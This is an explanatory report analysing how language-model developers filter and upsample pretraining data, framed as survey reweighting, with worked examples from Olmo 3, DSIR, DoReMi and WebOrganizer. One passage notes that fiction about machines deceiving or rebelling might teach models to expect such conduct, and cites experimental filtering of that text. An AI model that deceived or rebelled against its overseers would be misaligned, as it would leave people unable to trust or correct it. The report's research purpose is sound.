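# Filtering and Upsampling Pretraining Data, Analysed as Survey Reweighting

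## How training corpora are filtered and how surveys are weighted

The developers of a large language model choose the text it learns from. They delete some of the documents they have collected and show the model others several times. Many of these choices concern quality, since spam and garbled pages teach a model little. Others concern values. A developer may not want the model to know how to culture a pathogen, to write pornography or to recite a stranger's medical history. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they describe a population from a sample in which some groups appear too often and others too rarely. Over most of a century, they have worked out how this imbalance affects an estimate, when weights can correct the error and when no method can.

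### From web crawl to training mix

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise, over and over. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model so that it would have given that token a higher probability. Over a text of N tokens, training drives down the average loss

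L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all the tokens before it).

If the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, 90 times before "Canberra" and 10 times before "Sydney", a model minimises its loss on those cases by giving the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A real model does not fit each phrase separately, but training always pushes its predictions towards the frequencies in the text, so a developer who changes the frequencies changes the predictions. Two shorter stages follow pretraining. Midtraining uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text, and post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) turns the text predictor into an assistant.

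Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of that from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Few developers publish how they turn such a crawl into training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its open model family Olmo 3, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every step.

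The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They first applied simple rules, using a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites and dropping pages that were too short, too long, too full of symbols, or repetitive. They then used a language classifier to keep only pages with English text. Many duplicates remained, because crawlers revisit the same sites and sites copy one another. The team deleted exact copies, then near-copies (keeping the most recent version), and finally cut long passages that recurred across documents, such as page headers and footers.

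| Step | Web documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| After deleting exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After deleting near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

Those 9.7 billion documents hold about 8.1 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia brought the pool, which is all the text available for training, to about 9.3 trillion tokens. The mix, which is the text the model trains on, including repetitions, came to 5.9 trillion tokens.

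The mix has different proportions from the pool. Web pages fell from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion tokens, while code rose from 137 to 409 billion. To find such proportions, the team trained many small models, of 30 million parameters each, on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would give the lowest loss on a set of test tasks. For web text, that blend had far more science and software than the web does. Within each topic, the team favoured pages with high quality scores, dropping the lowest-scoring pages and repeating the highest-scoring ones. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed at least one token, roughly one in eighty of those in the crawl.

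Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier to prefer pages resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations over ordinary web text. Cruder quality rules can also tilt a corpus against a subject, even if nobody intended it. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI ran a widely used set of these rules over the technical web pages it had decided to keep. The rules would have deleted 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each of three categories (mathematics, code and other science pages), about 1.8 trillion tokens in all.

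### From population to weighted estimate

A survey starts from a target population, the full set of units that the statistician wants to describe. For example, a bus company might want to know what share of the ten adults in a parish ride the bus every week. Eight of them live in the village and two on outlying farms. Four of the villagers ride weekly and neither of the farm residents does, so the true share is 40 percent.

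The company draws names from a list called the sampling frame, and anyone missing from it cannot enter the sample. Suppose the frame is a register with all ten names. The company can afford four interviews and wants to hear from both farms, so it selects both farmers and draws two of the eight villagers at random. A farmer's probability of selection is 1 and a villager's is 2/8, or 1/4. If one of the selected villagers rides the bus and the other does not, one respondent in four is a rider. This estimate of 25 percent is too low because farmers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the parish.

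Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Each respondent counts as 1 divided by his or her probability of selection, so a villager stands for four people and a farmer for one:

(4×1 + 4×0 + 1×0 + 1×0) / (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 4/10 = 40 percent.

The weighted estimate matches the true figure for only some samples. The company could have drawn 28 different pairs of villagers. Of these, 16 contain one rider and give an estimate of 40 percent, 6 contain two and give 80 percent, and 6 contain none and give zero. The average over all 28 is exactly 40 percent, the true figure, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased. Without weights the average is 25 percent, and repeating the survey would not correct it.

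If one of the two villagers refuses to answer, the usual fix is to double the other's weight to 8, which assumes that the two are alike in their bus use. If riders are more willing than non-riders to talk to a bus company, that assumption fails and the estimate is too high on average. Coverage loss, where the sampling frame leaves some people out, is worse because weighting cannot correct it. If the company works from a list of village addresses, a farmer's probability of selection is zero, and the farmer's weight is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Even a perfect survey of the village would give an estimate of 50 percent.

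When a census supplies true totals, statisticians often adjust the weights further until the weighted sample matches them. They call this calibration weighting. It is unrelated to calibration in machine learning, where a model is calibrated if, for example, the events it rates as 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time.

AI developers already make some use of inverse-probability weights. Reflection AI tested a detector for scanned pages on which its text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself. Such pages are rare, so the company oversampled the pages most likely to have this fault and weighted each sampled page by the inverse of its sampling probability. The detector's scores (89.5 percent precision, 92.0 percent recall) therefore describe its performance on the whole corpus, not just on the oversampled test set.

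### Why developers filter for values

Value-motivated filtering means removing text because of what it might lead a model to know, say or value, rather than because it is badly written or duplicated. The plainest motive is to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. In 2025 Anthropic described using a classifier to find and remove harmful information from pretraining data, mainly information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said it filtered at this stage because once a model has learned such material, it can be hard to remove all of it without damaging the model's other abilities.

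Filters most often target toxic and sexual text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes two filters used for ELMOD, a small German-first model. One removes profane text, and the other blocks web addresses on a ready-made list that covers adult sites, malware and fake news. A developer who uses such a list also accepts its maintainers' judgement of which news is fake.

Filtering personal data requires finer distinctions, since a name and an employer are harmless on a conference paper but private on a bank statement. For Olmo 3's academic PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues chose to consider whether a document of that type is meant for the public. One language model checked the first page for sensitive details, and another identified the document type. Rules that combined the two results removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs, leaving 148 million.

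A newer reason to filter is that stories and essays in which machines deceive or rebel might teach a model to expect that behaviour of AIs, including itself. Researchers have pretrained models on corpora without such text to see whether the models behave better. This filtering is still experimental, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists it among the measures in its 2026 training-data summary.

Developers can also upsample text they approve of, showing it to the model more often than it occurs in the pool, by repeating documents or adding new ones. For example, in China, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus". According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment tools could serve censors, the corpus reflects what party leaders consider safe for training local models. *Position* also notes that keyword and domain blocking can easily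 remove a particular fact or event, but removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier, which better language models are making easier to build.

### What developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, so the largest companies now disclose a little about it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI filters to reduce personal information. To screen out content that is illegal in the EU, it uses keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with fingerprints of known material. It also excludes certain piracy sites and follows robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access. A site that opts out is similar to a person who refuses a survey interview. OpenAI may also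 add text by generating synthetic examples, for purposes that include safety.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has one sentence on illegal content, which lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The summary doesn't mention weapons text, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5's training data went through a filter like the one of 2025. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for an older model, is more specific about what is filtered, listing pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material.

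Reflection AI removed sensitive personal information and sexual and other "not safe for work" content from Beam's corpus. It has yet to add filters for individual harms, which it plans to do for future models. This gap is notable because the developer releases its weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards more easily than they can add knowledge it never learned.

These documents show that safety filtering of pretraining data is normal practice and usually targets sexual content and personal data, but not how much text it removes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no counts of removed documents and no classifier thresholds, and both left the optional field for further information on data processing empty. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what fraction of any kind of text was kept in the training data for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Researchers testing the effects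 of filtering have to rely on open corpora, such as Olmo 3's, and on models trained for the purpose.

### A filter as a set of weights

Albalak and colleagues describe data selection as a function that assigns each piece of text a whole number: 0 if the developer removes it, 1 if it stays, and more if the model sees it repeatedly. A survey statistician would call these numbers weights. This report tests whether a filter can be treated as a set of weights, in which case survey theory should predict its side effects. Predictions should become biased when deletion depends on what the model has to predict, just as a survey about commuting would be biased if only bus riders answered. Precision should fall when a few documents have much of the total weight. If every document of some kind has weight 0, no later reweighting of the same corpus should restore what is missing.

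The analogy has limits. Nobody drew the web at random, so a document has no known probability of selection to invert, and it is unclear what population a corpus describes. The purposes also differ. The bus company uses weights to undo a distortion its own survey design created, whereas Ettinger and colleagues chose theirs to improve scores on test tasks, and a developer who deletes weapons text wants the distortion. Reflection AI did both for a single model, using inverse weights to make a test set representative and then training on a mix in which code appears 2.32 times on average and multilingual web text 0.71 times.

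Neural networks also differ from averages. In a simple survey estimate, each answer enters separately, so a farmer's reply does not affect the estimate for villagers. A network uses the same parameters for all its training text, so it may reconstruct deleted material from what remains, or get worse at a neighbouring subject that nobody filtered. A respondent with a weight of 8 counts exactly eight times, whereas repeating a document brings rapidly diminishing returns after a handful of appearances, according to earlier findings cited by Ettinger and colleagues. These differences should affect the prediction about bias least, because it needs little more than the link between frequency in the text and probability in the model. The prediction about coverage is more vulnerable because it assumes that a model cannot infer what was missing from its training text.

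## Which population a training corpus describes

A sample can misrepresent a population only if someone has said which population it should describe. The bus company specified its population, the ten adults of the parish, before it drew any names. Developers who train a language model on web pages rarely state their choice, and different choices lead to very different answers about whether the corpus is representative.

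Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2 percent of adults think the Earth is flat, and that people who reject this belief wrote nine in ten of the web pages about it. How common should the flat-Earth view be in a model's predictions?

### Five possible targets

If the target is all people, the answer is 2 percent, the share that a good opinion poll would find. Some social scientists use models as substitutes for polls. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, reviewed studies in which models simulate survey respondents and concluded that the models do well on issues that people discuss widely online. The flat Earth is widely discussed online, but mostly by people who don't believe in it. A model answering as a believer would have more parodies than sincere statements to learn from.

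All written text is a larger target population, and nobody can check a corpus against it. For example, believers may talk mainly in private messages and closed groups, which crawlers do not reach. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) argues that collecting all human speech and writing would raise ethical, legal and practical problems, and expresses the hope that nobody ever does it.

If the target is all web pages, one page in ten on the subject endorses the belief, five times its share among people. But a statistician could count each page once or weight it by how many people are likely to see it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for Common Crawl in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They measured exposure with PageRank, which estimates how much time a person following links at random would spend on each site. The roughly 900 best-connected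 sites in each crawl held 4.2 percent of the text pages but 30.2 percent of the exposure. If large science sites do most of the debunking, pages endorsing the belief make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online.

The questions users will ask are a fourth candidate, and the closest to what a developer is selling. Many people who ask about the flat Earth probably want to know why anyone believes in it. Ettinger and colleagues moved towards this target when they built a quality classifier that favours text resembling chatbot conversations. However, a population of questions only determines which subjects matter, so the developer still needs another standard for the answers.

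Finally, a developer can aim for a population that doesn't exist, such as the writing of people who know the Earth is round and fairly describe those who disagree. Sincere claims that the Earth is flat would then have a frequency of zero. This is a reasonable target for a product if the developer states it in advance. Otherwise, the developer could define the target as whatever the filter leaves, and no filter would count as wrong.

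### The web before any filter

A developer who chooses none of these usually gets a sixth target by default, the contents of Common Crawl. The web changes constantly and nobody has a list of its pages, but Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in each of its crawls. Visokay and colleagues could therefore use the index as a sampling frame and draw 5.1 million pages with known probabilities. Their results describe the archive, and how well it represents the web depends on how the crawler chooses pages.

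Common Crawl's crawler chooses what to fetch largely by links. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that the crawler uses harmonic centrality to decide which hosts to visit and how deeply. A host is roughly a single website, and its centrality is high if a few clicks lead to it from most other hosts. In a simulation with a budget of a tenth of the pages, visiting hosts in order of centrality reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .jp), while a random order reached 422. Ostendorff estimates that the real crawl of early 2024 left out 58 million pages that the crawler knew of and that one quality filter judged good. News publishers and scholarly repositories were over-represented among these missed pages. The .uk domain had 6 percent of the hosts and 23 percent of the missed pages.

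The archive looks much better at the coarser level of languages and subjects. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared a sample of one billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites. The crawl had a similar mix of languages and subjects, except that it had less adult content and more German. However, two collections can have equal amounts of politics and still differ in what is written about it.

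The people who write web pages are not a random sample of humanity either, since access to technology is unequal and much conversation happens on closed platforms. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of the text pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 30 percent on .com sites and 6 percent on .gov sites. It was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English, so a developer who keeps only English text from a recent crawl gets a higher share of these pages than the full crawl has.

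A frame can also list the same unit more than once, which gives it extra chances of selection. Copies that come from repeated visits to one page are errors in the frame. Where many sites have published the same text, the copies should stay if the target population is web pages. If the target is distinct documents, they should be deleted, as the Olmo 3 team did. Deletion also discards some information about quality, since earlier research cited by Ettinger and colleagues found that widely copied text tends to be of higher quality.

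Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5 percent of the million most visited sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2025 and 10.6 percent blocked OpenAI's. As with refusals in a survey, the resulting bias depends on which sites refuse. Among news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. If there were 100 outlets of each kind, about 45 high-rated and 96 low-rated ones would remain, and the high-rated share would drop from half to under a third.

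Unlike a person who declines a survey, a website that blocks a crawler can remain in the data through pages collected earlier. More than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages from Common Crawl, came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025. Some sites also block only certain crawlers. *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*, for example, admitted OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while barring others, so nonresponse can differ between developers crawling the same web.

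The effect on finished corpora is less clear. In FineWeb, the larger English corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of tokens from news outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent between the 2020 and 2025 releases. The drop fits the pattern of opt-outs but doesn't prove that they caused it. Over a similar period, the share of FineWeb that a classifier judged educational rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

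A non-probability sample is one whose selection probabilities are unknown. Statisticians have methods for reweighting such samples, and *nonprobsvy* (Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2025) lists the assumptions that most of these methods share. First, inclusion must not depend on the quantity of interest once known characteristics are accounted for. Second, every unit must have had some chance of inclusion. Third, one unit's inclusion must not affect another's. Web corpora break the third assumption most obviously, because crawlers and robots.txt files often admit or exclude whole sites at once. Pages on the same site also resemble each other. Ostendorff found that about half the variation in quality scores was between hosts. Closed platforms break the second assumption, and whether the first holds has to be argued case by case.

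### Meng's identity

How wrong can a very large but skewed sample be? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the average in a sample and the average in the population:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the size of the population and n the size of the sample. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between the quantity of interest and an indicator that is 1 for units in the sample and 0 for the rest. If units with larger values are more likely to be sampled, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. The middle factor measures how much of the population is missing from the sample. It is zero for a complete count and 1 when the sample covers half the population, whatever the population's size. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. If everyone in the parish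 rode the bus, σ would be zero and any sample would give the right answer.

The formula gives the correct error for the parish sample of two farmers and two villagers, one of whom rides the bus. The sample includes one of the parish's four riders and three of its six non-riders, so ρ is −0.25. The middle factor is √(6/4), or 1.22, and σ is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. The product of the three is −0.15, which is the difference between the unweighted sample's estimate of 25 percent riders and the true share of 40 percent.

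The derivation makes no assumption about how units entered the sample. Random sampling matters because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N, or 0.00001 for a population of ten billion. Other selection methods don't guarantee this, and if ρ stays the same as the population grows, the error grows relative to that of a random sample of the same size.

The formula also gives an effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen units that would produce an error of about the same size. A random sample of m units has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives

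m ≈ n/(N − n) × 1/ρ².

Meng applied this to the polls before the 2016 US presidential election, which together had reached, at a rough guess, up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. To estimate ρ, Meng compared answers to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the votes cast. The correlation between taking part and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. In an evenly split electorate, this would arise if 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answered and 1.05 percent of everyone else did. Even such a small correlation makes m equal to 1/99 × 1/0.005², or about 400. The 2.3 million responses were therefore about as accurate as 400 random ones, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points rather than the 0.06 points a pollster would have reported by treating them as a random sample.

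Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Collecting more responses in the same way narrows the reported margin of error but does not remove the bias in the estimate.

### The identity applied to a training corpus

Olmo 3's published counts make it easy to apply the formula to training data, which neither Meng nor Ettinger and colleagues do. The pool had 9.67 billion web documents, and 3.15 billion of them contributed to the mix. Suppose half the documents in the pool have some feature, such as naming a politician, and someone uses the mix to estimate how many do. The formula's result depends on ρ, which nobody has published.

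| Assumed ρ | Documents kept, with and without the feature | Error in the estimated share | Random documents with the same typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 34.9% and 30.2% | 3.6 points | about 190 |
| 0.029 | 33.9% and 31.2% | 2.1 points | about 570 |
| 0.005 | 32.8% and 32.3% | 0.4 points | about 19,000 |

Meng uses the first value to show how much harm a small-looking correlation can do. The second comes from Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They deliberately skewed a sample of people's ratings of chatbot responses, making responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be picked as others. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.029, and the resulting bias matched that of a typical online panel of volunteers. Assuming 0.05 is therefore on the pessimistic side for a survey, but it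 may be too optimistic for a quality filter, which deliberately selects documents by their content. ρ could be well above 0.05 for features that the filter selects for and close to zero for features unrelated to quality or topic.

Anyone who has both the pool and the mix, as a developer does, can estimate ρ by counting how often a feature appears in a random sample of each, whereas a pollster has to wait for the election to learn it.

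These figures describe one average over the pool, counting each kept document once even if the mix repeats it. They do not mean that Olmo 3 learned only as much as 190 documents could teach it, or that each of its predictions is off by 3.6 points. Keeping more science pages makes "enzyme" more common in the corpus, but it need not change which word follows "The capital of Australia is". Selection biases a prediction made from context under narrower conditions than it biases an average.

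### Whether a corpus should be representative

Some researchers hold that a language model should reflect language, or the world, as it is. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) points out that anyone who says these models learn from actual use will find it hard to justify deleting spam, abuse and bad grammar as "low quality", because people do write them. The paper suggests replacing the name "language model" with "corpus model", since nobody would be surprised to find that a corpus is biased. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti want developers to adjust their sampling for opt-outs so that training sets stay representative.

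*Changing the World by Changing the Data* argues that anything less than all speech and writing is a sample, and that unequal access to technology, privacy and copyright protection skews it at any size. This was a response to a reviewer who thought concerns about sampling were out of date because training sets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe". Meng's formula supports the paper's argument, since adding documents makes up for a fixed ρ only when the sample includes nearly the whole population.

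The opposing view is that representativeness was never the aim. Ettinger and colleagues chose their proportions to do well on test tasks, so on this view it is no fault that the result differs from the web. Conversely, Ostendorff argues that Common Crawl's neglect of high-quality hosts is to be expected, because the archive is intended as a broad sample for many uses. A representative corpus would not make a model truthful either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that next-token training rewards likely text, whether or not it is true, so a model trained on a perfect sample of the web would learn the web's common mistakes with nothing to reduce their weight.

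The second view is right that departing from the web is not in itself an error. The web represents neither humanity nor the truth well, and a developer may choose a different target. But that choice limits what the model is good for. There is no reason to expect a model trained on text selected for helpful explanations to reflect how many people doubt vaccines, and a social scientist who uses it in place of a poll needs to know that.

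Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two roles of training data. A forum thread full of insults is evidence of how people talk, and it is also an example that a model can copy. A model could learn from such threads to estimate what share of forum replies contain an insult, or it could imitate them and insult its own users at the same rate. Hardly anyone wants an assistant that imitates them, but an accurate estimate calls for representative data, or at least data that someone has corrected.

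A forum thread is both evidence of how people write and an example for the model to imitate. Pretraining doesn't separate the two, because the loss rewards the model for continuing a thread as the forum did. The model can still learn that insults belong in forum threads and not in an assistant's replies, since its predictions depend on context, and post-training can strengthen that distinction. Deleting the threads is a blunter method because it removes the evidence along with the example. If a developer removes every page by a flat-Earth believer, the model will be less likely to assert that the Earth is flat, but it will have to learn what believers think from other people's descriptions, which are often mocking.

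## Filters and upsampling as weights on documents

If a developer deletes every page by a flat-Earth believer, each remaining page becomes a larger share of the corpus. One formula describes both the deletion and this increase, as well as repetition and most other ways of adjusting a corpus.

### The reweighting formula

Let p(x) be the probability of getting document x in a random draw from the pool, and w(x) the weight that the developer gives it. The probability of drawing x from the resulting mix is

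q(x) = w(x) p(x) / Z, where Z = Σ w(x) p(x).

Z is the average weight over the whole pool, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Only the relative weights affect q, so showing every document twice lengthens training but leaves q unchanged.

Deletion sets w to 0 for some documents and leaves it at 1 for the rest, so Z is the share of the pool that remains. Most filters score each document with a classifier and set w to 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it. Because classifiers make mistakes, a group of documents can have an average weight between 0 and 1. If a filter deletes 90 percent of weapons text and mistakenly deletes 2 percent of chemistry pages, their average weights are 0.1 and 0.98.

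Other filters delete documents partly at random. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) describes the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. A classifier gives each web page a score f between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to formal text, and the filter keeps the page if f exceeds 1 − β, where β is drawn separately for each page from a Pareto distribution with shape 9. A page's weight is its probability of being kept, which is (2 − f)⁻⁹ if the distribution starts at zero. That is 42 percent for a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent for 0.5 and about 0.2 percent for zero.

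Repeating a document gives it a weight above 1. The developer has to add synthetic documents to the pool before weighting them, because a document that is missing from the pool has p(x) = 0, and no weight can raise that.

A developer can also show a document once and multiply its loss by w. The average loss under q is

Σ q(x) loss(x) = (1/Z) Σ p(x) w(x) loss(x),

so a loss weight of 3 and three showings give the same average. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents a framework for adjusting data during training, credits Zhao and colleagues with a formal version of this point. They treat selection as reweighting with weights of 0 and 1, and mixing as reweighting with one weight for each domain, meaning each source or category of text.

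Suppose a pool contains four kinds of text, in proportions made up for this example. The developer deletes all the forum text because it contains too many insults, and later trains on the reference pages three times.

| Kind of text | Share of pool | Forums deleted | Forums deleted, reference pages tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 40% | 57.1% | 36.4% |
| Forums | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference pages | 20% | 28.6% | 54.5% |
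| Fiction | 10% | 14.3% | 9.1% |

After the deletion, Z is 0.7 and every surviving share grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. There are still four news pages for every fiction page. Tripling the reference pages raises Z to 1.1, and news falls below its original share even though its weight is still 1. In general, a share changes by the factor w/Z. In the Olmo 3 mix, code has an average weight of 3, but its share of the tokens rose 4.7-fold because the mix was only 0.63 times the size of the pool.

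In experiments on filtering, researchers usually train the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens. In the example, the filtered model would train on no forum text and 43 percent more news, so a difference between the two models could come from either change.

### What weights are for

The bus company gave each villager a weight of 4 because it had selected villagers with probability 1/4. These weights compensate for known selection probabilities, so each has a correct value. Nobody can calculate such weights for web pages because their selection probabilities are unknown.

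Statisticians who don't know the selection probabilities can still weight a sample to match known population totals. Suppose half the web pages in a population are about science and half about sport, and 60 percent are articles and 40 percent forum threads. A sample of 100 pages has too much sport and too many threads. If the statistician also knew the population share of each combination, such as science articles, they could use post-stratification, which weights each page by its combination's share of the population divided by that combination's share of the sample.

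When only the separate totals for topic and format are known, the usual method is raking. The statistician scales the science and sport pages until the topic totals are right, which changes the format totals. Scaling the articles and threads then corrects the format totals but changes the topic totals a little. The statistician repeats the two steps until both sets of totals are right.

| Pages | In the sample | After raking | Weight |
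| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science articles | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Science threads | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sport articles | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Sport threads | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

Calibration weighting generalises both methods. It uses the weights closest to the original ones that reproduce every known total, including totals of numerical quantities such as document length. All three methods assume that the science articles in the sample resemble those outside it, and matching the totals does not test this assumption.

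Weights can also express a preference. A developer who gives forums a weight of 0 to avoid insults isn't estimating anything, so the weight can be unwise but not inaccurate. The arithmetic is the same for all these weights, but only some have a population against which to measure error. Two well-known algorithms for choosing training data mix these purposes.

### Importance resampling and DoReMi

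A developer who knows the target distribution q can rearrange the formula to get the weights, up to a constant: w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A document that is twice as probable in the target as in the pool gets a weight of 2. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an entire document, so DSIR (Data Selection with Importance Resampling), the method of Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, compares only word counts.

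It needs a sample of the text that the developer wants more of, such as Wikipedia and books. The program assigns every word and every pair of neighbouring words to one of 10,000 buckets, then measures how often each bucket occurs in the target sample and in the pool. It calculates a document's weight as

w(x) = Π (target frequency of bucket j / pool frequency of bucket j)^(uses of bucket j in x).

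If the bucket containing "enzyme" is five times as common in the target as in the pool, each use of "enzyme" multiplies the document's weight by five. The program then draws the desired number of documents, with probabilities proportional to their weights and without drawing any document twice. The ban on repeats limits how far the method can shift a corpus, because a developer who selects the entire pool gets the same pool back whatever the weights.

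DSIR took only 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine to choose 100 million documents from the Pile, a public training corpus. The researchers tested it on eight text-classification datasets. For each one, they used DSIR to choose similar text, trained an existing model further on that text and then tuned it for the task. The average score was 83.8, compared with 82.6 for randomly chosen text and 83.5 for sources experts picked by hand. Choosing the worst target for each task lowered scores by 6 percent on average.

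DSIR matches known totals, in this case word frequencies, but someone has to choose the target, and the method matches nothing beyond those frequencies. This would seriously limit filtering by viewpoint, because a page that defends the flat Earth and a page that debunks it use much the same vocabulary and could receive similar weights.

DoReMi, short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, needs no sample of wanted text. Xie, Pham and colleagues, in *DoReMi* (2023), applied it to the Pile, which has 22 domains, including web pages, medical papers and computer code. The procedure has three steps:

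1. Train a small reference model, of 280 million parameters, on the corpus's existing proportions.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy. At each step, measure its excess loss on every domain, which is its loss minus the reference model's. Raise the weights of the domains with the highest excess loss, so that they count for more in the proxy's next update. At the end, average the weights over the whole of training.
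3. Sample a new training set in those proportions and train the large model on it.

Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps domains that are simply hard to predict from receiving all the weight. The aim is to minimize the largest excess loss in any domain, which suits a developer who doesn't know what mix of domains users will need. But the developer still has to define the domains, and the resulting weights depend on that choice.

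On the Pile, the share of general web pages rose from 11 to 61 percent, while PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, fell from 10.7 to 0.5 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new proportions scored 6.5 points higher on a set of question-answering and word-prediction tasks. It also predicted text better in every domain, including those whose share had fallen. Xie, Pham and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that extra text from the others improves prediction in every domain.

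However, a proxy with a billion parameters produced different weights, in which another web collection gained the most. DoReMi's weights are therefore one workable choice among several, not a measurement of what each domain is worth. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) calls methods of this type "notoriously unstable" and says they take a great deal of compute to run. The Olmo 3 team instead predicted the best blend from the results of many small models.

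### Weights that nobody chose

A developer who sets a single quality threshold also sets a weight for every topic, usually without knowing what it is. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured these weights with WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or religion, and separately into 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained small classifiers on those labels, and then applied the classifiers to 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl.

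They then applied two popular quality filters, each keeping the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the factor w/Z by which each filter changed a category's share.

| Topic or format | Share before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
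| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Health | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Religion | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.7 | 2.9 |

Since 30 of 200 billion tokens survived, Z is 0.15, and a factor of 3.8 means that FineWeb-Edu kept about 57 percent of the science text. It kept about 3 percent of the entertainment text. Although FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext are both supposed to measure quality, they also changed the shares of subjects that people filter because of their values. FineWeb-Edu removed nearly all adult content and raised the share of religious text by 70 percent, while DCLM-fasttext slightly raised the share of adult content.

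Wettig and colleagues measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from these shifts in topic and format. They copied each filter's proportions but chose pages at random within each category, then trained models of about a billion parameters and tested them on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on the unfiltered corpus gave an average score of 51.6, and training on FineWeb-Edu's selection gave 54.2. Matching only FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats gave 53.8, recovering 84 percent of the gain. The same test for DCLM-fasttext recovered only 35 percent, so most of its benefit came from choosing particular pages within each category.

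The 84 percent is a ratio of two small differences, 2.2 and 2.6 points, so a half-point shift in either score would change it considerably. It also covers only test scores, not the filter's whole effect. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on pages from the unfiltered corpus. Perplexity was 12.1 for the unfiltered model, 12.9 for the model with copied proportions and 14.7 for the one with the real filter. FineWeb-Edu therefore changed the text within categories considerably, even though this added little to the scores.

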